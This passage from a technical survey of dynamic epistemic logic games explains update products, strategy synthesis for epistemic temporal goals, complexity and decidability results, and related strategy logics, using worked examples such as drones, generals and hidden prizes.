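- A fact p is true in (w, α) if post(α, p) was true in w.

*Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022) defines the product for actions that change only what agents know. For such actions, the third rule copies the labels of w.

### One product in full

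*Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* illustrates the product with two agents, a and b, who do not know whether p is true. Neither agent can tell the two worlds apart: w, the actual world, where p is true, and u, where p is false.

An action α now makes p false. Agent a notices it, but as far as b can tell, nothing may have happened. The action model therefore also contains an action α′ that does nothing:

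| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| α | p | p becomes false |
| α′ | none | none |

Agent a can tell α from α′, but b cannot. Two worlds and two actions give four pairs, but we exclude (u, α) because p is false in u.

| Pair | In the product? | p afterwards | Looks the same to a as | Looks the same to b as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w, α), the actual one | yes | false | only itself | all three |
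| (w, α′) | yes | true | (w, α′), (u, α′) | all three |
| (u, α) | no | – | – | – |
| (u, α′) | yes | false | (w, α′), (u, α′) | all three |

Agent a now knows that p is false. It also knows that p was true before, since α could not have happened otherwise. Agent b still does not know whether p is true.

Agent b has learned nothing but has lost some knowledge. Before the action, b knew that a did not know whether p was true. Now b considers (w, α) possible, where a knows that p is false, so b no longer knows that a is ignorant. Because ≈_b is an equivalence relation, b must consider the actual action possible, so an agent in these games can never be completely unaware of an action. DEL in general allows relations under which b would wrongly believe that α′ had happened. Maubert and colleagues exclude such relations from games between agents because it is unclear what a uniform strategy would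 mean for an agent with false beliefs.

*Strategic Reasoning under Imperfect Information with synchronous semantics* (Pinchinat, 2024) gives an example in which each agent knows something the other does not. General a has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell general b, who does not yet know. The messenger either arrives or is caught, and b can tell the two events apart but a cannot. If the messenger arrives, b knows about the attack, but a does not know whether b knows. If a could announce the attack publicly instead, the product would keep only the world in which a has decided to attack, and the decision would be common knowledge.

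### From repeated products to an infinite arena

A game repeats the product. Let M be the initial epistemic model and A the action model. Then

M_0 = M and M_(n+1) = M_n ⊗ A

where ⊗ is the update product. A world of M_n has the form w α₁ α₂ … α_n, which lists an initial world and the n actions taken since. The positions of the arena are the worlds of all these models together, and a move adds one more action to the list.

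Two positions look the same to agent a if and only if they have the same number of actions, their initial worlds look the same to a, and their actions at each step look the same to a. Agents therefore have synchronous perfect recall by construction.

The arena is infinite. In the example with α and α′, M_0 has two worlds, M_1 has three and M_2 has four. Every world has a successor under α′, but α is possible only where p is true. At each stage, p is true in exactly one world, the one in which play started in w and only α′ has happened. Each stage therefore has one more world than the last, so M_n has n + 2 worlds.

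To turn this structure into a game with turns, the labels also record which agent moves next. Each action belongs to one agent, and the action alone determines who moves after it. The description must also meet three conditions:

- All initial worlds agree on who moves first.
- If an agent cannot tell two actions apart, both actions pass the turn to the same agent.
- If the agent to move cannot tell two histories apart, the same actions are available after both.

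The first two conditions ensure that everyone always knows whose turn it is. Without the third, a uniform strategy might prescribe an action that is impossible after one of the two histories.

In the example, neither a nor b can be the agent that takes α, because α is available in w but not in u, and neither agent can tell these worlds apart. The action must belong to a third agent who can see whether p is true.

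The third condition also affects how a modeller describes sensors. In the patrol, a drone flies to C, and then an agent representing nature takes an action that reveals C's status to the drone. The drone cannot have separate actions "fly to C and find it safe" and "fly to C and find it unsafe", because it does not know beforehand which is available.

### Two players and a finite automaton

An action model is propositional if no precondition contains K. Even for such models, no algorithm can decide whether a team of two has winning strategies against one opponent. Maubert and colleagues proved this in 2019 for goals F φ in which φ has no temporal operators. Since LTLK can express these goals, synthesis for LTLK goals is undecidable too.

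Their proof uses a game that Coulombe and Lynch had studied in work on cooperative video games. The players feed bits into a finite automaton, a machine that changes its state with every bit. Each round has three parts:

1. The opponent feeds in two bits, β and β′.
2. Player a learns β but not β′, then feeds in a bit.
3. Player b learns β′ but not β, then feeds in a bit.

The team wins if the automaton starts some round in a good state without having started an earlier round in a bad one. Coulombe and Lynch had proved that no algorithm can decide whether the team can guarantee a win.

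This game is easy to describe with propositional actions. A few basic facts encode the state of the automaton (three suffice for eight states), and each action updates them according to the bits it feeds in. The goal is only that the automaton reaches a good state in time, so φ does not contain K either. As in Pnueli and Rosner's proof, the difficulty is that each team member has information the other lacks.

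In the printed version, a learns β by taking an action whose precondition depends on β. This violates the third condition above, because a does not yet know β. The proof still works if the opponent takes this action instead.

### Propositional actions with hierarchical information

For propositional actions, a finite arena can replace an infinite one. The effects of an action and the truth of a precondition without K depend only on the current facts. After the first move, the algorithm therefore needs to record only the last action and the facts that are now true, rather than the whole list of actions. Agents tell these positions apart by the last action alone, and anything else they know comes from remembering earlier positions.

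In the example with α and α′, this gives the two initial worlds and at most 2 × 2 = 4 other positions. Play can reach only three of the four, since p is never true immediately after α. Five positions thus replace an infinite arena. In general, the size of the finite arena is at most

|M| + |A| · 2^k

where |M| and |A| are the sizes of the two models and k is the number of basic facts. It can still be very large, since 20 facts already allow more than a million combinations.

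Preconditions with K prevent this simplification. Suppose general b may attack only if b knows that a will attack. Whether b may attack then depends on what has happened to the messenger and on what b has observed, so the current facts alone don't determine this. A game with such preconditions may have no equivalent finite arena.

A team has hierarchical information in a DEL game if its members can be ordered so that each can distinguish any two initial worlds, and any two actions, that the next one can. The finite arena is then hierarchical too, so the algorithm in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* for LTLK goals under the uninformed reading applies to it. Synthesis is therefore decidable, although its complexity is nonelementary. According to *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals*, this result probably fails under the informed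 reading.

### Public actions never add possible worlds

An action is public in DEL if every agent can tell it apart from all other actions. Public actions may change facts, and their preconditions may contain the knowledge operator K, but they still lead to a finite arena.

As in explicit arenas with public actions, agents can be uncertain only about which world play began in. Each initial world therefore leads to at most one world that is relevant to what the agents currently know. An action can remove that world, if the action's precondition is false there, or change its facts, but it cannot produce more than one world from it.

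Suppose that there are m initial worlds and p basic facts. Each initial world has either dropped out or survived with one of 2^p combinations of facts, which gives 2^p + 1 possibilities per world and (2^p + 1)^m for all of them. A position must also specify which world is the actual one, so the number of positions is at most

m(2^p + 1)^m

For m = 3 and p = 2, each world has 4 + 1 = 5 possibilities, so the three worlds together have 5³ = 125. Multiplying by the three choices for the actual world gives a bound of 375. The actual world cannot have dropped out, so it has only four possibilities, one for each combination of facts, and the other two worlds have five each. This lowers the count to 3 × 4 × 5² = 300.

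This count leaves out the last action, which can matter if play may start in several worlds. Suppose player 1 can see whether p is true, player 2 cannot, and player 1 can ring either of two bells. Everyone hears which bell rings, so player 1 can use the bells to signal whether p is true. But ringing a bell changes no facts, and both bells would lead to the same position. To keep the signal, the position also has to record the last action. Recording it multiplies the bound by the number of actions and doesn't affect the complexity class.

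The resulting arena has only public actions in the sense of Belardinelli and colleagues, so their algorithm can solve the game. The algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the arena and doubly exponential in the length of the goal. The arena is exponential in the size of the DEL description, so the total time is doubly exponential. Synthesis for LTL with full information is already 2EXPTIME-hard, so synthesis for LTLK goals and public actions is 2EXPTIME-complete.

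### A correction to the 2019 algorithm

For public actions and goals F φ, Maubert and colleagues gave a more direct algorithm in 2019. It tries the players' actions one after another and keeps only the current epistemic model in memory. To ensure that strategies are uniform, whenever a team member a chooses an action, the algorithm also switches to each world that a considers possible and requires the team to win from there.

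*Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* reports that this step is faulty. For example, suppose p is true in world w and false in world u, and agent a cannot tell the two worlds apart. Play starts in w, and the only action is public and copies the value of p to another fact r, which is false at first. The goal is F r. Agent a wins by taking the action once, since p is true in w. The 2019 algorithm also continues from u, where r stays false, so it finds no winning strategy.

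If play can start in only one world, the algorithm can omit the step, because with public actions any winning strategy can be made uniform. If two histories start in the same world and look the same to a, they contain the same actions, so they are the same history. Histories that start in other worlds are not outcomes, so after each of them the strategy can prescribe the same action as after the matching history from the actual start. The complexity results of 2019 therefore still hold. If several initial worlds count, as in subjective winning, uniformity is a real restriction and the method is unsound. The 2020 paper avoids this problem by constructing the finite arena first.

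### Public announcements and eager strategies

A public announcement is a public action that changes no facts, apart from whose turn it is. It removes the worlds in which the announced formula is false. If there are no such worlds, the announcement is uninformative and the model stays the same. For example, an agent can pass its turn by announcing something that is always true.

Every informative announcement removes at least one world, but never the actual world. A play that starts with ten worlds therefore contains at most nine informative announcements, although it may contain any number of uninformative ones.

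The synthesis problem is PSPACE-complete for public announcements under three restrictions:

- The game is round-robin, meaning that the agents take turns in a fixed circular order.
- Play can start in only one world.
- The goal contains no X, and no temporal operator stands inside K.

The patrol goal meets the last restriction, as do secrecy goals and F K_a K_b p. The goal K_a F aborted does not.

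To see why uninformative announcements can be skipped, take two agents, a and b, and two worlds. The fact p is true in the actual world and false in the other, and only a can tell them apart. The goal is F K_b p. Suppose that under a's strategy both agents first pass, and a then announces p:

| Moment | Worlds left under this strategy | Worlds left if a announces p at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
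| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both strategies achieve the goal. The second is eager, meaning that if an agent would eventually make an informative announcement under the original strategy, provided nobody else made one first, it makes that announcement on its first available turn. Both strategies produce the same models in the same order and differ only in how many times the models are repeated. This difference cannot change the truth value of a formula without X, but it can change that of a formula with X, such as XX ¬K_b p, which is true under the first strategy and false under the second.

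More generally, every outcome of the eager version matches some outcome of the original strategies, apart from repetitions. So if the original strategies win, the eager ones win too, and an algorithm needs to search only for eager strategies. In a round-robin game, every agent gets a turn each round, so the team never has to wait more than one round for an informative announcement. Opponents may delay their own announcements for many rounds, but again the delay doesn't affect whether a goal without X is met.

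In the lemma that describes the outcomes of eager strategies, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* prints the sizes of the successive models as

|s₁| < |s₂| < … < |s_n|

The lemma has two small errors that don't affect the theorem. Its inequality signs should point the other way, because informative announcements remove worlds. Also, the number of times each model before the last repeats should be at most the number of agents, not strictly less. With two agents, for example, a model can last for two moments if agent a makes an informative announcement, agent b passes, and agent a makes another.

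The algorithm searches all sequences of announcements whose length is at most the number of agents times the size of the initial model. At the end of each sequence, it assumes that the model no longer changes and checks the goal on the resulting path. This check takes polynomial time because a formula K_a φ without temporal operators depends only on the current model, so the algorithm can treat it as a label. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it explores one sequence at a time.

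The problem is also PSPACE-hard, even for goals F φ. Maubert and colleagues prove this by reduction from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether formulas such as "for some value of x₁, for every value of x₂, χ is true" are true. The initial model has a world for each variable, and an announcement can remove that world. A variable counts as true if its world remains and false if it has been removed. The team chooses the values of the "for some" variables, and the opponent chooses those of the "for every" variables. The goal is for χ to be true, with each variable replaced by "agent a considers the world for this variable possible".

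### From planning to games with LTLK goals

These games developed from epistemic planning. Given an epistemic model, an action model and a formula φ without temporal operators, the planning problem is to find a sequence of actions after which φ is true. The planner has no opponent, and the agents in the model only observe.

Maubert and colleagues add opposition in two stages. In the first, a controller and an environment take turns choosing actions. Both see everything, while the agents still only observe. In the second, the agents become the players and must use uniform strategies. The table combines their results, and the planning results they cite, with the results for LTLK goals.

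| Problem | Public announcements | Public actions | Propositional actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find a plan that reaches φ | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| controller against environment, goal F φ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| team of agents, goal F φ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable; decidable with hierarchical information | undecidable |
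| team of agents, LTLK goal | PSPACE-complete under the three restrictions | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable; decidable with hierarchical information | undecidable |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in exponential time. A useful plan of announcements has fewer steps than there are worlds, so a computer can check it quickly. When the controller plays against an environment, it needs a response to everything the environment may announce, so a single sequence is no longer enough.

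For public actions, the controller's problem is EXPTIME-hard even if there is only one world, so nobody is uncertain about anything. The difficulty then comes from the changing facts and the opponent. For propositional actions, the problem takes at most a tower of k + 1 exponentials if the K operators in φ are nested at most k deep.

Planning is undecidable in general, even if the preconditions contain no nested K operators and the postconditions contain no K operators. In 2019, Maubert and colleagues described it as still open whether planning is decidable when the actions also change no facts.

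Some older planning problems are special cases of these games. In conformant planning, the planner must find a sequence of actions that works whatever happens, without observing anything along the way. This corresponds to a single player who cannot tell any of the opponent's actions apart. A uniform strategy for such a player is a fixed sequence of actions.

A team achieves a goal F φ as soon as φ is true, whatever happens later. It can therefore satisfy F (K_a p ∧ ¬K_b p) by letting a learn p first, even if b learns it one step later. LTLK can also require that b never learns p, as in F K_a p ∧ G ¬K_b p, that an agent stays informed, as in the patrol, or that an agent learns something again and again. For public actions, allowing these goals raises the complexity from EXPTIME to 2EXPTIME. For propositional actions with hierarchical information, the problem remains decidable.

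### Simultaneous moves and later work

The update product handles one action at a time, so the agents in these games must take turns. Maubert, Pinchinat and colleagues, in *Concurrent Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extend it to simultaneous actions. In their example, a container stands on the left or the right, one robot can push it to the right, and another can push it to the left. If both push at once, their actions conflict, and a scheduler cancels as few actions as possible to resolve the conflict. One robot's push then succeeds, and the other robot effectively waits.

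The cancelled actions also affect what agents know. An observer who cannot tell pushing from waiting may not learn which robot succeeded, or whether either pushed. The new product therefore must cover every choice the scheduler could have made.

For these games, Maubert and colleagues study a logic whose formulas can also refer to strategies. Deciding whether such a formula is true is 2EXPTIME-complete if all actions are public, everyone can see which actions the scheduler cancels, and different actions remain distinguishable after cancellation. The problem is also decidable for propositional actions with hierarchical information, again with nonelementary complexity. In both cases, they prove decidability by replacing the infinite arena with a finite one and adding the scheduler as an extra agent that sees everything.

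*Boolean Observation Games* (2022) instead uses a single action model to represent a whole strategy profile (one strategy for each player), so one update product gives the result of playing those strategies. The model's preconditions don't contain the knowledge operator K, although the players' goals may.

In *Reasoning about Reachability and Concurrency in DEL Games*, Stranieri (2022) summarises the results on turn-based and simultaneous games and plans to connect them with Strategy Logic, a more expressive language for statements about strategies. Pinchinat covers the same work in the 2024 overview and uses automata to explain the decidability results for propositional actions. For these actions, a finite automaton can recognise the possible action sequences, and others can read two sequences side by side and determine whether an agent can tell them apart. These automata represent the whole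 infinite arena, so an algorithm can answer many questions about it without building the successive products.

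## What if each agent has its own goal, or the goal is about strategies?

An LTLK formula describes a good play. The requirement that a team have strategies that guarantee such plays is in the definition of winning, not in the formula. A goal therefore cannot include a claim about strategies, such as that an intruder never reaches a position from which it has a strategy guaranteed to obtain a secret. The definition also does not cover games in which each agent has its own goal.

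### Moving the strategies into the formula

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), due to Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, has an operator for "these agents have strategies that guarantee". Its extension ATL* allows any combination of temporal operators after it. Maubert and colleagues use a version with knowledge operators, which has two kinds of formula:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | K_a φ | ⟨T⟩ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

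A history formula φ is true or false after a history, and a path formula ψ is true or false on a whole play. ⟨T⟩ψ is true after a history h if the agents in team T have uniform strategies that make ψ true, from the end of h, on every play that continues h and follows those strategies from there. K_a φ is true after h if φ is true after every history that looks the same as h to agent a.

Since ⟨T⟩ψ is a formula, it can be negated or used inside another goal. For example, ⟨T⟩G ¬⟨b⟩F K_b p means that the team can prevent b from ever having a strategy that guarantees learning p. This is stricter than the secrecy goal G ¬K_b p, because it fails as soon as b has such a strategy, even if b never uses it. The inner operator ⟨b⟩ is evaluated without regard to strategies already in use, so b's strategy must work even if the team abandons its own.

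To express "the team wins for the LTLK goal φ" in an arena with one initial position, we write ⟨T⟩ before φ and replace each K_a in φ with K_a⟨∅⟩, where ∅ is the empty team. The replacement is necessary because K_1 X safe_C is not a formula of this logic, since the truth of X safe_C after a history depends on how the play continues. In LTLK, K_1 ranges over plays, so it covers the histories that drone 1 cannot tell apart and all their continuations, whereas in ATL* it covers only the histories.

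The empty team makes no choices, so ⟨∅⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ is true on every continuation. K_1⟨∅⟩X safe_C therefore means the same as K_1 X safe_C in LTLK. These continuations include those on which the team departs from its strategies, so the translation gives the uninformed reading. If K_a has no temporal operator inside it, as in the patrol goal, adding ⟨∅⟩ does not change the meaning.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) applies formulas of this kind to voting, for agents without memory. A coercer c tells a voter how to vote and can punish disobedience:

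⟨c⟩F (¬K_c obeyed → punished)

⟨c⟩G (K_c obeyed → ¬punished)

In the paper's example, the coercer has a single strategy with which it eventually punishes the voter unless it learns that the voter obeyed, and avoids punishing a voter it knows to have obeyed. To express this, both conditions must be under a single ⟨c⟩, because two separate operators would allow a different strategy for each condition.

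### Knowing that a strategy works, and knowing which one

Suppose a host hides a prize behind one of two doors, and agent a, who did not see where, may open one door.

| Strategy | Prize on the left | Prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| open the left door | wins | loses |
| open the right door | loses | wins |

Each column contains a win, so ⟨a⟩X prize is true wherever the prize is. K_a⟨a⟩X prize is therefore also true, meaning the agent knows that some strategy works. But neither row contains two wins, so there is no strategy that the agent knows will work. This difference remains if strategies must be uniform, since both strategies in the table are uniform.

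Logicians call knowing that a strategy exists *de dicto* knowledge and knowing which one it is *de re* knowledge. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) distinguishes them by the order of two operators. In a small game, B knows that some move wins but does not know of any particular move that it wins. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a military example in which the British know from an intelligence report that some strategy will save a convoy, but not which one.

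It also matters when the agent must have a strategy. Before the host hides the prize, ⟨∅⟩X⟨a⟩X prize is true because, whichever choice the host makes, some strategy will then work, but ⟨a⟩XX prize is false because it requires a single strategy that works after both choices. Both formulas would be true if the agent could see the prize. LTLK synthesis always requires the second kind of strategy, which is fixed at the start and must work whatever follows.

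In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) build *de re* knowledge into the strategy operator. A team can achieve ψ only if the same strategy works after every history that the team cannot rule out by pooling its observations. The members also act on these pooled observations, as if a supervisor collected them and told everyone what to do.

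In one example, a couple, Alice and Bob, each receive a short or a long task at work, but never both the long one. Afterwards one must fetch their child and the other must shop, but whoever has the long task finishes after the supermarket closes. Without communication, they cannot guarantee that both errands get done. If Alice has the short task, she must shop because Bob may have the long one. The same holds for Bob, so when both have short tasks, both shop and nobody fetches the child. A supervisor who knows both tasks can always divide the errands. Model checking is decidable for this logic with perfect recall, because pooling knowledge turns each team into something close to a single agent.

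### Agents with separate goals

Each agent i can have its own LTLK goal φ_i. If play starts in a single fixed position and every agent follows a uniform strategy, exactly one play results. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent whose goal fails on that play could achieve it by switching to another uniform strategy while the others keep theirs.

Rational synthesis adds a goal for the whole system. The task is to find strategies that achieve this goal and form a Nash equilibrium. A designer who does not control the agents can then recommend these strategies to them, because no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

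As an example, let a hider put a coin into one of three boxes while a seeker s looks away. The seeker then opens one box. With coin_j for "the coin is in box j", their goals are

- seeker: F (K_s coin_1 ∨ K_s coin_2 ∨ K_s coin_3)
- hider: G (¬K_s coin_1 ∧ ¬K_s coin_2 ∧ ¬K_s coin_3)

Under the uninformed reading, the seeker learns where the coin is only by opening the right box, since a wrong guess leaves two boxes where it could be. This game has no equilibrium. If the seeker opens the right box, the hider would have done better with another one, and if the seeker opens a wrong box, the seeker would have done better with the right one. The seeker had no way of knowing which box was right, but a better strategy rules out an equilibrium even if the player could not have identified it. If both players chose boxes at random with equal probability, neither could improve its chances, but the strategies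 here are not random.

If the seeker may open two boxes, an equilibrium exists. After opening two different boxes, the seeker always knows where the coin is, so the hider cannot gain by moving it.

Under the informed reading, the seeker in the game with one opened box knows the hider's strategy, and so knows where the coin is before opening anything. The hider fails whatever it does, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

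### Epistemic Strategy Logic

ATL* cannot express a Nash equilibrium, because ⟨T⟩ does not name the strategies it refers to, so a formula cannot keep one agent's strategy and change another's. Strategy Logic gives strategies names. Several extensions with knowledge share the name Epistemic Strategy Logic. The one in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* has these operators in addition to those for time:

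| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o φ | there is a strategy x, uniform for observation o, such that φ is true |
| (a, x) φ | φ is true once agent a adopts x |
| (a, ?) φ | φ is true once agent a drops its strategy and may act freely |
| A ψ | ψ is true on every outcome of the strategies now in use |
| K_a φ | φ is true after every history that looks the same to a |

In this language the order of the operators separates the two kinds of knowledge about strategies. Knight and Maubert (2015), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, give formulas of this pattern, which look as follows for the two doors:

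| Formula, when a chooses a door | Meaning | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) A X prize | some strategy works | true |
| K_a ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) A X prize | a knows that some strategy works | true |
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o K_a (a, x) A X prize | some strategy is one that a knows to work | false |

Knight and Maubert's own quantifier has no mark o and ranges over all strategies, uniform or not. To require uniformity where it matters, one adds to the formula the condition that at every moment there is an action that agent a knows it is about to take.

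Model checking for such rich languages is undecidable in general. ATL without knowledge operators is already enough, as *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proved. But Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed that ATL* becomes decidable when observation is hierarchical, and Maubert and Murano proved a similar result for their logic, under two conditions:

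- A strategy quantifier inside another must have an observation at least as fine as the outer one.
- A formula K_a φ must not refer to the outcomes of strategies chosen outside it.

The second condition excludes the last formula in the table of the two doors, because x is chosen outside K_a. In this example, a modeller can avoid the problem by starting before the host hides the prize. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) A XX prize, which doesn't use K_a, then requires one strategy that works for both doors.

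Rational synthesis seems to violate the first condition. The formula starts by choosing strategies x_1, …, x_n for all agents, from the least informed to the best informed. It then tests whether each agent i could do better:

⟨⟨y⟩⟩^(o_i) (i, y) A φ_i → A φ_i

If some strategy y would achieve φ_i, then agent i's present strategy must already achieve it. For the less informed agents, the inner quantifier over y has a coarser observation than some outer ones. Maubert and Murano therefore let y use perfect information. This does not change the truth of the formula because, with the other strategies fixed, any y leads to a single play. Agent i could produce the same play by following a fixed list of actions, even if it observed only the passing of time.

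Rational synthesis for LTLK goals is therefore decidable on hierarchical arenas under the uninformed reading, although the algorithm is nonelementary. This result covers the coin game, whose arena is hierarchical because the hider sees everything the seeker sees.

### Agents whose view changes

In most logics of knowledge and time, the arena fixes what each agent can observe. In Maubert and Murano's logic, an agent that adopts a strategy marked with an observation o then observes the game through o. This can model a robot that loses a sensor, or an official who receives a higher security clearance.

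Suppose that at moment 5 drone 1 gets a camera that also shows the status of zone C, and that the camera breaks at moment 8. Two histories look the same to the drone if their positions match under its ordinary view up to moment 5, under the camera's view from moment 5 to moment 8, and under the ordinary view again from moment 8 on. At moments 5 and 8, the positions must match under both views. The drone therefore still remembers what the camera showed after the camera breaks, but it can at most infer the status of C at moment 4.

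Quantifiers inside a goal can describe what an agent could learn if it observed the game differently. Maubert and Murano give the example of a goal where agent a must reach a point at which it knows that, whatever strategy agent b uses with observation o, b may never come to know p. Their algorithm can handle this goal on a hierarchical arena if o is at least as fine as the observation of every agent whose strategy the algorithm has to find.

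### Strategies without names: the epistemic mu-calculus

The epistemic mu-calculus combines K_a and a next-step operator with formulas that refer to themselves. The formula νZ.φ(Z) describes the largest set Z of histories that equals φ(Z), and μZ.φ(Z) describes the smallest. The calculus can express common knowledge of p between a and b as νZ.(p ∧ K_a Z ∧ K_b Z), so model checking it with perfect recall is undecidable.

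Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, express "a has a strategy that keeps p true for ever" as

νZ. ⋁_α K_a (p ∧ ⋀_β [α, β] Z)

where [α, β]Z means that Z is true after a takes action α and the others take β. At every moment, a must have an action α of which it knows that p is true now and that Z will be true again afterwards. The choice of α comes before K_a, so a knows which action to take.

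A strategy for F p is harder to handle, because p may become true at different moments on plays that look the same to a. Agent a may then achieve F p without ever knowing that p is true, like the agent waiting for the courier. A similar formula with μ works if the modeller adds a label for "p has been true", but adding the label changes the arena.

Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus*, proved that no formula works for all arenas without such a change, even for one agent that observes only the passing of time. Such an agent's strategy is a sequence of actions. Every formula of the calculus corresponds to an automaton that reads the tree of all histories and has some number q of states. They build 2^(q+1) trees, each with a different winning sequence. There are only 2^q sets of states, so in two of the trees the automaton visits a certain node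 in the same set of states. If the part below this node in one tree replaces the corresponding part of the other, the automaton still accepts. But two branches of the resulting tree need different sequences, so the agent has no winning strategy.

With full information, the ordinary mu-calculus can express everything that ATL can, but this no longer holds when some information is hidden. Bozianu, Dima and Enea identify a decidable fragment of the epistemic mu-calculus, in which knowledge operators for two agents may share a free fixpoint variable only if one agent sees at least as much as the other.

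### What LTLK gains by leaving strategies out

An LTLK goal cannot express that an opponent lacks a strategy, that an agent will later know which strategy works, or that no agent gains by deviating. In return, synthesis only has to choose strategies once, at the start, for one team. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete with full information and LTL goals, whereas Knight and Maubert recall that model checking for Strategy Logic is nonelementary even with full information. Model checking for ATL* with knowledge need not be harder than synthesis, since it is also 2EXPTIME-complete when all actions are public.

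When only one set of strategies is in use, a modeller can also choose between the informed and the uninformed reading once for the whole goal. When a formula introduces several strategies, the modeller may have to decide separately for each K_a which of them the agent knows. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes this choice explicit by storing the strategies in the system's state. Its knowledge operators can list the strategies that an agent takes into account, such as its own or a teammate's. For agents that know only their current observation, the complexity of model checking ranges from PSPACE to EXPSPACE, depending on which operators the formula may use.

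*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) also lets the modeller specify who knows that another agent knows a strategy. In one of its card games, player a can inform player c that she holds a certain card. If player b knows a's strategy, b can work out from a's action that she holds the card. Player a can foresee this only if she knows that b knows her strategy.
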